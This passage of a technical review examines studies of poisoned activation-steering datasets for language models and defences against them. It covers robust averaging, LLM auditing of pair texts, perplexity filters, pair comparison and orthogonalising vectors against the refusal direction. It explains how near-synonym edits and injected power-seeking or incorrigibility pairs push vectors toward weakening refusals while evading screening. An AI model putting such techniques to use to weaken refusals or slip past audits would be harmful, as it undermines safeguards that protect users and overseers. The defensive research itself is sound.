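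Raising the steering strength to restore the advertised behaviour also amplifies the injected one. Suppose the two behaviours are unrelated, their vectors have length 1, and the attacker replaces 30% of the pairs. The corrupted vector then contains 0.7 of the advertised vector and 0.3 of the injected one. If the user raises the strength until the advertised part is back at 1, the injected part rises to 0.43.

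The two larger models, Mistral and OLMo, did not always show the injected behaviour. When Anderson and colleagues mixed incorrigibility pairs into the coordination dataset, both models lost some of the coordination effect, as Llama had, but did not become more incorrigible. Anderson and colleagues say such discrepancies were in the minority, and suggest that the range of directions in which steering works differs between models.

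There may be a simpler explanation for this pair of behaviours. Moderate corruption mostly weakens the clean coordination vector's push towards corrigibility. The two larger models were already very corrigible without steering, so the push probably had little effect on them. If their vectors are related in the same way as Llama's, removing the push would not change much either.

The effects of corruption were less predictable when the injected behaviour was related to the advertised one. The vectors for coordination and power-seeking had a cosine similarity of 0.80, and those for power-seeking and wealth-seeking had 0.77. In such cases, corruption changed the scores less and sometimes strengthened the advertised behaviour. Anderson and colleagues speculate that a mixture of related examples helps the vector capture a more general concept. But the corruption still clearly pushed the model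 towards the injected behaviour.

Lee-Valiant averaging usually reduced the injected behaviour in these cases too, but less consistently. It often made a loss of steering slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the estimator dropping some of the genuine texts.

### When the estimator drops the wrong texts

The clearest example of this failure comes from Anderson and colleagues, who mixed power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset. Using the Lee-Valiant estimator instead of the plain difference of means moved the vector closer to the power-seeking direction. They explain that the estimator treated the wealth-seeking activations as the outliers, which gave the power-seeking pairs more weight in the average.

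The estimator has no information about which behaviour the user wants. It only knows how far each activation lies from a rough centre, and when two groups of texts overlap, the genuine ones may be farther out. Let $D$ be the distance between the average activations of the genuine and injected texts on one side of the dataset, and let $T_g$ and $T_i$ be the total variances of the two groups. By the same reasoning as for swapped labels, the genuine texts have the larger expected squared distance from the centre when

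$$T_g - T_i > (1-2\varepsilon)D^2.$$

If the two behaviours produce very different activations, $D^2$ is large and the injected texts stand out. When the activations are similar, $D^2$ is small, and the estimator tends to drop texts from whichever group varies more. The failure could occur simply if the wealth-seeking texts covered a wider range of situations than the power-seeking ones. This is only one possible mechanism, though. Similar steering vectors do not guarantee similar activations, because two datasets can cover very different situations and still produce vectors that point the same way.

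In the worst case, where the estimator drops only genuine texts, the defence would make the vector somewhat worse without visibly breaking it. If the attacker has replaced 240 of the 800 wealth-seeking pairs, or 30%, and the estimator drops 240 texts from each side, 320 genuine texts and 240 injected ones remain on each side, and the injected share rises to 43%. The reported cosine similarity between the wealth-seeking and power-seeking vectors is 0.77. Assuming that these vectors are equally long and that the dropped texts are typical of their group, the resulting vector's cosine similarity with power-seeking would rise from 0.88 to 0.92, while its similarity with wealth-seeking would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96.

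Anderson and Phillips had seen something similar when they simulated a tight cluster of corrupt points no farther out than the clean ones. With a lot of corruption, several estimators, including a simplified Lee-Valiant method, seemed to do worse than the plain average, and they suspected these methods were removing the wrong points. When the clean data had 25 times the variance, the same Lee-Valiant method nearly matched the average of the clean points until corruption became very high. A defender who doesn't know how the clean activations are distributed can't easily predict which result to expect.

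The estimator reduced the injected behaviour for most of the related pairs, but it turned this vector towards that behaviour. Both results can hold because this vector is a single example and the effect on direction varied from pair to pair. In addition, cosine similarity compares direction and ignores length, so a vector can point more directly at power-seeking and still steer the model less towards it if the vector is shorter.

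### What a user would notice

People who test a steering vector usually check whether it produces the advertised behaviour and whether it makes the model less capable. Neither check reliably detects this kind of corruption. Anderson and colleagues warn that an injected behaviour could go unnoticed because the main behaviour does not change dramatically.

The capability check used TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that stands in for a much longer test of general knowledge. Scores barely changed when the steering data was corrupted. The paper concludes that the corrupted vectors were not pushing the model's activations outside their normal range. A 100-question test could miss a small loss of ability, but a longer one would probably not help much, since a model can become more power-seeking without getting worse at history or chemistry.

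TinyMMLU scores varied more with the artificial activations from the warm-up test. Those activations did not come from real texts, so they could turn the vector in directions that no natural dataset would produce. A capability test may therefore detect clumsy tampering with the vector but miss tampering with the pairs.

Users normally read a model's answers rather than its logits, so Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with open-ended questions. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. The ratings were noisier than the logit scores but broadly agreed with them, as did a simpler measure, the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the answer that showed the behaviour. These checks make it less likely that the corruption changed the logits without visibly changing what the model wrote.

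Reading the pairs can help because this kind of attack requires many bad ones. If 20% of a large dataset is corrupt, a person who reads 20 pairs at random has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad pair. They would recognise random characters immediately and would probably notice a swapped label, but a power-seeking pair in a wealth-seeking dataset would be much easier to overlook.

### Other estimators and larger datasets

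Anderson and colleagues also tested other robust estimators on the coordination dataset with incorrigibility pairs mixed in: median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning. All of them did worse than the Lee-Valiant estimator, and most produced nearly the same results as the difference of means computed on the corrupted data. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers.

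This nearly reverses the ranking from Anderson and Phillips's simulations, where quantum entropy scoring, with its threshold corrected for small samples, was the most consistently successful method and Lee-Valiant was among the weaker ones in some of the hardest tests. The clean data in those simulations were normally distributed. Anderson and colleagues think quantum entropy scoring failed on steering data because real activations are not normally distributed, and because there were more dimensions than texts. It would therefore be unwise to choose an estimator for steering by its theoretical guarantee or its performance on simulated data.

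They also tried subtracting the two activations in each pair before taking a robust average of the differences. The order doesn't affect a plain average, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. With robust averages, subtracting first gave no consistent improvement and typically removed less of the corruption than averaging the two sides separately.

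Those published comparisons use pairs for an opposed behaviour, and swapped labels might give a different result. Genuine pairs have an average difference of $\mathbf{v}$ and swapped pairs have $-\mathbf{v}$, so the two groups are twice as far apart as when the estimator uses only one side of each pair. The gap in squared distance is then four times as large, at $4(1-2\varepsilon)\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$. In theory, this should make swapped pairs easier to find.

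Anderson and colleagues also tested expanded datasets with 8,068 training pairs, about ten times as many as before. They corrupted the data either by swapping labels or by mixing power-seeking pairs into incorrigibility data. The results varied much less between runs, but the corruption did about as much damage as before, and Lee-Valiant averaging still repaired only part of it.

They infer that small samples are not the only reason robust estimators fall short. That seems right, although 8,068 texts per side is still small by the standards of the theory. With 4,096 dimensions, the error term $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls only from 2.3 to about 0.7. The algebra also shows that a larger dataset would not help a plain average, because if 30% of the pairs are corrupt, the average contains 30% corruption whether there are 800 pairs or 8,000.

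The results may also depend on the corrupt fraction that the user has to supply. Anderson and colleagues followed the default settings from the simulations, in which Anderson and Phillips usually supplied the true fraction. If the steering experiments did this too, their results apply to a defender who knows how much of the dataset is bad but not which part. On clean simulated data, the error of the Lee-Valiant method rose significantly as the suspected fraction increased.

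### Injected corruption and deliberate poison

Anderson and colleagues did not design their corrupt pairs to get past any estimator, so their results show how Lee-Valiant averaging handles bad data that is in a dataset by accident. They cannot show what would happen if an attacker selected or wrote pairs whose activations lay close to the genuine ones. The wealth-seeking example is a warning, because the estimator failed there even though nobody had designed the data to defeat it.

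They also did not test whether injected pairs can weaken refusals. The experiments with unrelated behaviours, where Lee-Valiant averaging partly restored the vector, are the closest to an attack that mixes refusal pairs into the lowercase dataset. Harmful requests may also produce activations far from those of ordinary prompts, which would help the estimator. But nobody can infer an attack success rate from multiple-choice questions about power or wealth. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poison did weaken refusals, but it consisted of small edits to most of the texts, which no robust average can be expected to remove.

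As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, and no estimator appears to have clearly beaten Lee-Valiant on poisoned steering data. The nearest advance is in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which deals with datasets that are unbalanced by accident. In a small experiment on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the researchers sorted examples into five topics and built two datasets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

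A method based on centred averages produced a vector that captured the topic as well as the concept. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the method's steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The new method uses the variation within and between the labelled groups to try to filter out variation that the groups share. On the unbalanced data it scored 0.543, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.07 with the topic direction. This score was close to the 0.583 achieved by a method that uses each example's topic, which the new method does not need.

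The same approach may not work against poisoned pairs because an injected behaviour, unlike an unbalanced topic, varies with the labels, just as the advertised behaviour does. For example, power-seeking pairs in a wealth-seeking dataset have power-seeking answers on the positive side and other answers on the negative side. A method that removes only what the two sides share could therefore leave the power-seeking behaviour in place.

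## Experiments on screening the texts of the pairs

Robust averaging cannot remove a shift that most of the texts share, so a defender against that kind of poison has to check something else, most obviously the wording. In June 2026 Aidakhmetov and colleagues had a strong language model read 960 poisoned texts, and it flagged 17. No other group appears to have published a test of text screening on poisoned steering data. Comparing the two texts of each pair is a much simpler check that might have exposed most of these poisoned datasets, but nobody seems to have tried it.

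### The poisoned datasets

The study used two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with four harmless attributes for each: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and formatting text in bold. Each of the eight combinations of model and attribute had a dataset of 20 pairs, built like the lowercase pairs described earlier. The researchers poisoned each dataset three times with different random seeds, which gave 24 poisoned datasets, and averaged the results over the three runs.

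As in the lowercase example, the attack swapped about 4–6% of the tokens, mostly for near-synonyms, in both the positive and the negative texts. This turned all eight vectors towards the anti-refusal direction. Cosine similarities with that direction were at most 0.10 in absolute value for the clean vectors and averaged between 0.22 and 0.59 for the poisoned ones.

The poisoned vectors had an attack success rate of 0.20 to 0.55, which was 19 to 51 percentage points above the clean vectors at the same strength. The clean rate was below 0.11 in seven of the eight combinations and 0.25 in the other, lowercase on Gemma. That clean vector produced lowercase on only 14% of harmless prompts, so a user would probably have discarded it. The highest rate, 0.55 for lowercase on Llama, also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

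Tests on harmless prompts did not reveal the poison in the other combinations either. Attribute compliance stayed within 0.07 of the clean vector's in six of the eight and rose in the other two, by as much as 0.11 for Spanish on Gemma.

The judging looks reliable, since all three judge models agreed on 96% of the responses to harmful requests. The main experiments added the vector only while the model processed the prompt. For two combinations, the researchers also tried adding it at every step of the answer, at a lower strength, and the attack still worked. The success rate rose from 0.02 to 0.43 for Spanish on Gemma and from 0.06 to 0.40 for lowercase on Llama. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

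### What the auditor found

Aidakhmetov and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and instructed it to flag any text that was harmful, unethical, similar to a jailbreak or adversarially tampered with. For calibration, they also gave it harmful prompts, harmless prompts and the pair texts from before the attack.

| Texts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 128 | 128 |
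| Harmless prompts | 128 | 0 |
| Clean pair texts | 320 | 0 |
| Poisoned pair texts | 960 | 17 (1.8%) |

The auditor can clearly recognise an openly harmful request and leave an ordinary prompt alone. It is less clear whether the auditor can recognise tampering, because none of the control texts contained subtle edits.

Most of the 17 flags resulted from incidental wording. Eleven came from a single prompt, "Describe how a refrigerator works to a 10-year-old", in which the attack had replaced the refrigerator with a bartender, a harem or a stroller. Three more came from a text about eating a dead cow, in which a substitution had replaced the food with a human. An attacker who ran the same audit beforehand could replace these texts.

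A strict user could do better than the 1.8% figure suggests. Someone who discards only the flagged texts keeps 943 texts (the paper prints 941) and probably gets almost the same vectors. Rejecting every dataset that contains a flagged text would work better. The refrigerator prompt should appear at most twice in a dataset, once on each side, so its 11 flags must have come from at least 6 of the 24 datasets. All 17 flags together came from at most 17 datasets. The strict rule would therefore have rejected between a quarter and about 70% of the poisoned datasets.

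Screening might also reject honest datasets. It raised no false alarms on 320 clean texts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.9%. At that rate, nearly a third of honest 40-text datasets would contain at least one flagged text.

### Why the texts look harmless

The auditor looked for texts that were bad in themselves, but the harm comes from adding up many small shifts in activation. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^+$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^-$ be the shifts that the edits cause in the positive and negative text of pair $i$, and let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the anti-refusal direction scaled to length 1. The vector's component along that direction then changes by

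$$(\tilde{\mathbf{v}}-\mathbf{v})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^+\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^-\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

For the lowercase vector on Llama, a total shift of about half the clean vector's length is enough. If both sides contribute equally, the average text has to move by only about a quarter of the clean vector's length. Replacing "letter" with "message" can contribute to this shift without changing what the prompt asks for in a way that matters to a reader.

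The minus sign in the formula makes the auditor's task harder still. The anti-refusal direction points from harmful prompts towards harmless ones, so turning the vector that way requires moving the positive texts towards the harmless side and the negative texts towards the harmful side. An auditor searching for harmful content should find nothing in the positive texts, which have, if anything, become more innocuous in terms of the model's activations. The negative texts can also stay far from anything the model would refuse. The paper doesn't report whether the 17 flags came from the positive or the negative texts.

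Li and colleagues found that vectors from untampered pairs can also make jailbreaks more successful, so even a perfect screen for tampering would let some unsafe vectors through.

### Recomputing the vector

The bundle that Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider also comes with an equivalence certificate, which the user checks by recomputing the vector from the released texts.

This rules out one simple attack, in which someone publishes honest texts alongside a vector to which they have added the anti-refusal direction by hand. The attacker has to poison the texts instead. The usual formula then produces the poisoned vector, and the certificate is as valid as it would be for clean data, because it proves only that the computation was correct, not that the texts have a harmless effect on the model.

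Signatures and hashes also don't help if the attacker released the texts, because they only establish who released them and that nobody has changed them since. Recomputing would reveal the poison if the user had the original texts from another source, but such a user wouldn't need the bundle.

### Fluency filters and human readers

Filters against jailbreak prompts often measure perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token predictable from the ones before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

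$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Perplexity filtering works well against jailbreaks that append gibberish to a request, for which Aidakhmetov and colleagues give perplexities above 1,000. Isolated word substitutions are harder to detect because perplexity averages over the whole text. If a substitution in a 20-token prompt makes one token 1,000 times less likely and leaves the others unchanged, the perplexity rises by a factor of $1000^{1/20}$, or about 1.4. Five such substitutions raise it by a factor of 5.6, which might take a prompt's perplexity from 30 to 170.

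It is hard to say how well a perplexity filter would have worked against this poison, because the paper gives no perplexities for the finished pair texts. The attack included a fluency limit, but the limit was looser than the paper's figure for gibberish, so it does not guarantee that the texts read well. The paper reports perplexities only for the steered models' answers to harmless prompts, and these stayed in the normal range. A user would not notice anything odd in those answers, but a filter on the pairs might still have worked.

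A filter that scores only the least predictable tokens should be more sensitive than one that averages over all of them. Steering researchers already use such a score, Min-K%. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses it as one of several scores for selecting examples that the model probably saw during training, though to improve steering rather than for security.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe the altered texts as plausible paraphrases, but they did not test them on human readers. Some of the substitutions they list, such as "concise" for "short", or "China" for "Japan" in a prompt that makes sense for either country, would be very hard to spot. Others, such as "receipt" for "recipe" or "photosynthetic" for "photosynthesis", would probably look like mistakes, and most people would question a request to explain to a 10-year-old how a harem works.

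Some evidence comes from older attacks on sentiment classifiers, which also replaced words. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about film and service reviews altered by nine such attacks. The participants judged 60% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered and could pick out roughly half of the changed words. However, the questionnaire began by explaining that a program might have replaced some words, a warning that someone skimming a downloaded dataset doesn't have.

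However, a reader has many chances to notice this poison, because it altered at least 24 of the 40 texts. Even a reader who noticed only one altered text in ten would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one. They still might not reject the dataset, since unpoisoned datasets contain odd sentences too.

### Filters built for quality

Many researchers generate their pairs with a language model and filter the results to get better vectors. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses a filter from the persona vectors pipeline (Chen et al., 2025), which computes steering vectors for character traits. A model answers 20 questions under instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under instructions to show its opposite. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the filter keeps only answers that score at least 50 on both.

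This filter should catch much of the cruder corruption that Anderson and colleagues injected. It would reject random characters as incoherent and answers with swapped labels for showing the wrong trait. It would often reject pairs for another behaviour too, although an answer that shows both power-seeking and wealth-seeking could pass as either. Most of the near-synonym poison would probably get through, because the texts are still coherent and still show the advertised attribute. I inferred all of this from how the filter works, as I found no published test of it on poisoned pairs.

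*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a looser rule for a collection of 240 traits. The rule keeps a trait if at least ten pairs of instructions produce scores that differ by 50 points or more. This is a sensible way to drop traits the model can't express, but it would be a weak security screen, because a dataset with ten good pairs would pass whatever else it contained.

Another approach uses the activations instead of the wording. The steering vector is the average of the pairs' individual differences, $\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i^+) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i^-)$. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Where the similarity was higher, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer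 answers the wrong way. Low similarity is therefore a sign that the vector may not work well.

The same measure could help find bad pairs. If most of the data is clean, a swapped pair should point roughly backwards, and a pair of random texts should have a cosine similarity near zero. The measure would be much less useful against small edits to most of the texts, which could even raise the agreement. Suppose each pair's difference is the clean vector plus unrelated noise twice as long, which gives an agreement of 0.45. Suppose the edits then shift every difference by the same vector, at right angles to the clean one, until the average has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the anti-refusal direction. The average gets longer while the noise stays the same, so the agreement rises to 0.50. Real edits would vary between texts and add some noise of their own, so the agreement could move either way,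 and a high value is not evidence that a dataset is clean.

Researchers also disagree about whether geometric measures of this sort predict good steering. Braun and colleagues found that the separation between positive and negative activations was predictive as well, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that separation metrics predicted success poorly and that collecting more examples was a better use of effort. A further weakness of the agreement score follows from a point in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The score depends on how the positive and negative texts are paired, but the steering vector does not, so someone could reshuffle the pairs and change every score without changing the vector.

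### Screens that nobody seems to have tested

A defender could leave out one pair at a time and see how much the vector changes. Dropping pair $i$ from $N$ pairs moves the vector by

$$\mathbf{v}_{-i}-\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{d}_i}{N-1},$$

so with 20 pairs the change is one nineteenth of that pair's distance from the average. If a single pair were responsible for all the poison in the lowercase vector, its difference would have to contain a shift about ten times as long as the clean vector, and it would stand out immediately. But the near-synonym poison altered at least 24 texts, and therefore at least 12 pairs, so dropping any one of them would achieve little. Small datasets are noisy too. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one random sample to the next, whereas with 200 or more they were almost identical. Leaving out pairs might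 thus find a few extreme ones, but probably not much else.

Rewriting every text with another language model before computing the vector sounds more promising, because it would replace many of the words the attacker chose. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning and is mostly discouraging. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short answers that carried a hidden liking for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without overtly mentioning it. A judge model that was told exactly how the poison worked flagged only 1.4–5.8% of the answers. A judge that was not told flagged 0.1–1.2%, fewer than the 7.8% it flagged in clean data.

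Another model then rewrote every answer. Compared with a control that removed a random tenth of the data, this usually weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan as its favourite in answer to 24% of test questions instead of 78%, while GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in answer to 44% instead of 50%.

Rewriting might do better on steering data, because the poison there relies on particular words that happen to shift one model's activations, whereas a hidden liking could be spread through an answer's general style and survive a change of words. But a rewriter would preserve changes of content such as China for Japan. The user also couldn't confirm that rewriting had worked by comparing the vectors from before and after it, because vectors from honest data can differ just as much. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions in different prompt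 formats and got cosine similarities as low as 0.07, even though the vectors steered about equally well.

The easiest screen is to compare the two texts of each pair. In the clean datasets of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the positive text is the negative text plus an instruction. The attack edited the two texts separately, so they also differ outside the instruction. A few lines of code that strip out the instruction and compare what remains should flag at least 12 of the 20 pairs, unless the attack made the same edits to both texts.

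The user could also skip the comparison and rebuild the positive texts by adding the instruction to the negative ones. Any substitution would then appear in both texts of a pair, and much of its effect should cancel in the subtraction. Some of the effect would remain, because the model processes the instruction in the context of the altered words. An attacker who expected this would make matching edits to both texts from the start, and nobody has measured how far such edits could change a vector's direction.

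In other kinds of dataset, the two texts of a pair have less in common for a program to compare. The pairs in *Persona Non Grata* (2026) match in length, topic and sentence structure, so a program could check that those features match, but not that the exact words do. In the persona vectors pipeline, a model writes both answers freely, and two honest answers to the same question may share hardly any wording.

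## Experiments on checking and cleaning the finished vector

If screening the texts doesn't catch the poison, a user can still examine the vector that the texts produce. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that testing their poisoned vectors on harmless prompts and measuring the vectors' length revealed almost nothing. Measuring cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction did reveal the poison, and subtracting the component along that direction undid most of the jailbreak. But when Li and colleagues did the same subtraction on unpoisoned vectors, it removed only a small part of the vectors' effect on safety.

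### Harmless prompts and length

Poisoning changed attribute compliance on harmless prompts by at most 0.11, and the largest changes were improvements. The improvement was larger for Llama's lowercase vector when the researchers added it at every step of the answer. The clean vector then produced lowercase on 62% of harmless prompts, and the poisoned one on 90%.

The geometry helps explain why this check fails. The poison pushes along a direction almost at right angles to the advertised attribute. On a harmless prompt the model has nothing to refuse, so the push has little effect.

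Tests of general knowledge would probably not help detect a poisoned vector either. Li and colleagues tested their steered models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and TriviaQA, and most scores changed by less than five points. The largest change was an improvement, from 46% to 58% on MMLU for Qwen 7B.

Counting false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, might be more informative. Li and colleagues found that steering towards self-awareness weakened refusal and also made false refusals rarer. A sudden drop could be a warning sign, although most users would welcome it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not measure false refusals, so it is unclear whether their poison reduced them.

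The length of a vector is also a poor guide to whether it is poisoned. In seven of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. The exception was bold text on Llama, where the poisoned vector was 1.78 times as long, but only because the clean vector was unusually short. The poisoned vector's length was typical for Llama, so a user who had only that vector would have had no reason to suspect it from its length.

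Poisoning is unlikely to change a vector's length much. Suppose a vector is at a right angle to the anti-refusal direction, and an attacker only adds a component along that direction. Raising the cosine similarity to 0.48 makes the vector 14% longer. Unpoisoned vectors for different attributes can easily differ in length by more than that.

### Comparing the vector with the anti-refusal direction

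Cosine similarity separated clean vectors from poisoned ones much better. The clean vectors' similarities stayed within 0.10 of zero, while the poisoned vectors' averaged at least 0.22. Individual runs varied a little, but a threshold just above 0.10 would probably have caught every poisoned vector without rejecting a clean one. To run this check, a defender needs only the model, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and a few lines of code.

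All the clean vectors in this test were for languages or formatting, though, which have little to do with safety. Li and colleagues found that untampered vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness also point partly along the anti-refusal direction. A strict threshold could reject vectors like these, although that may still be the right decision.

Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to the damage. Poisoning raised it by 0.35 for Spanish on Llama and 0.37 for bold text on Gemma, and attack success rose by 19 and 25 percentage points respectively. For lowercase on Llama, cosine similarity rose by 0.47 and attack success by 51 points. For bold text on Llama, cosine similarity rose slightly more, by 0.49, but attack success rose by only 44 points.

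One reason is that cosine similarity ignores both the length of the vector and the steering strength. What the model receives along the anti-refusal direction is

$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}) = \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{r}),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ again has length 1. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a strength of 4 pushes as hard along it as an equally long vector with a cosine similarity of 0.20 and a strength of 2. Both strengths are within the range that Aidakhmetov and colleagues used. Since the attacker may be the one recommending the strength, it makes sense to check this product as well as the cosine similarity.

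### Subtracting the component

Instead of rejecting a suspicious vector, a defender can try to clean it. Orthogonalisation subtracts the component along the anti-refusal direction:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{def}} = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The result is exactly at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose the poisoned lowercase vector has length 1. Its cosine similarity of 0.48 means that it has a component of length 0.48 along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and removing it leaves a vector of length

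$$\sqrt{1-0.48^2}\approx 0.88.$$

Most of the vector remains, including nearly all of the part that produces lowercase. A clean vector with a cosine similarity of 0.10 keeps 99.5% of its length, so a user could apply the procedure to every downloaded vector without changing clean ones much.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied orthogonalisation to all eight combinations without changing the steering strength. The attack success rate fell by between 0.09 and 0.51, with a mean fall of 0.27. On average, this closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and clean vectors, and in three combinations the cleaned vector's rate was no higher than the clean vector's. Attribute compliance changed by at most 0.09. In the seven combinations where the clean vector worked properly, orthogonalising it changed its attack success rate by at most 0.05 and its compliance by at most 0.02.

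Cleaning worked less well than average in at least one combination, where it lowered attack success by only 0.09. Poisoning had raised attack success by at least 0.19 in every combination, so cleaning removed less than half of the added risk in that case. Harmful requests still succeeded at least 10 percentage points more often than with the clean vector.

Orthogonalisation does not restore the clean vector. Four of the eight poisoned vectors were shorter than their clean counterparts, but all eight would have been longer if the word substitutions had only added a component along $\mathbf{r}$. The substitutions must therefore have changed the rest of the vector too, and orthogonalisation does not remove those changes. They may account for some of the remaining attack success.

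The test may also have somewhat overstated how well the defence works, because the defence apparently removed the exact direction the attack had aimed at, computed from the same prompts. A real defender would use other prompts and get a slightly different direction. If the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9, about 19% of the original component would remain (0.09, down from 0.48), which would still be a large improvement.

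### Vectors that nobody poisoned

Li and colleagues studied ordinary steering vectors on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B, and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They computed vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and steered each model towards and away from each behaviour. They then gave it 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template adds instructions on how to begin the answer (prefix injection), and the other adds instructions not to use the usual wording of a refusal (refusal suppression).

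Steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points with plain requests, but often by more than 30 points with the templates. In the paper's opening example, Qwen 14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering. Steering it towards self-awareness with an unpoisoned vector raised this to 42%, and adding a template raised it to 80%.

The name of a behaviour was a poor guide to how its vector affected refusals. The sycophancy vector unsurprisingly made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, but the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more.

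Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted these effects much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how quickly attack success changed with the steering strength,

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5)-\text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate at the given strength, and fitted a straight line to $s$ against cosine similarity. With prefix injection, the line explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the models but only 2% in Qwen 3B.

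The result for Qwen 3B is less of an exception than it looks, because steering changed its attack success under prefix injection by only 1.4 percentage points on average, which left very little to predict. With refusal suppression, the line for the same model explained 88% of the variation. The 85% figure holds only for prefix injection. For Qwen 14B with plain requests, the line explained 61%. Each line was fitted to just nine vectors.

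The slopes of the lines differed greatly between models. On Qwen 32B, each 0.1 increase in a vector's cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction added about 19 points to the rise in attack success per unit of strength. On Llama 7B, it added less than 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Differences in vector length between models could also contribute, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Either way, a similarity threshold that is safe for one model may be far too lenient for another.

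Li and colleagues then used the same formula to subtract the refusal component from every vector. The table shows the average size of the change in attack success, whether a rise or a fall, before and after the subtraction. The averages are in percentage points and cover all behaviours and strengths.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
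| Llama 7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 |

The subtraction helped in every case, but the average reduction per model was only 11–25%. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since 1.5 points is one or two requests out of 100. Noise can't explain the results for the larger Qwen models.

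Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the component changes so little even though it predicts most of the effect. A single direction may capture only part of what controls refusal, and later layers may partly rebuild the component after it is subtracted. If the first explanation is right, vectors that overlap more with the refusal direction probably also overlap more with other directions that matter for safety. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction would then predict the whole effect, but subtracting that component would remove only the part it causes.

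This also suggests why orthogonalisation worked so much better on the poison. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack targeted the anti-refusal direction, so a large part of the damage lay along it. The vectors in the other study affected safety by accident, and those effects could lie in any direction. The two percentages also measure different things. The 82% is the share of the gap to a clean vector that was closed, while the 11–25% is the reduction in all changes relative to the unsteered model, including changes that made it safer.

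The subtraction removes useful components as well as harmful ones. A vector that happens to strengthen refusal loses that protection too. A defender could avoid this by subtracting the component only when it weakens refusal:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{def}} = \mathbf{v} - \max(0,\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Neither study tested this version. It may also keep a component the user doesn't want, because the vector against LGBTQ rights strengthened refusal and made the models reject many more harmless requests.

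Other researchers have also found that a vector can be unsafe even if no one has poisoned it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes how benign steering makes jailbreaks easier by moving the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, and by making the model more likely to begin its reply compliantly, after which it tends to keep complying. Korznikov and colleagues had already argued in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that activation steering compromises safety.

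### One refusal direction or several

How far orthogonalisation can be trusted depends on whether a vector can weaken refusal without a component along $\mathbf{r}$. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model they found cones with up to five dimensions. Such a cone contains every combination

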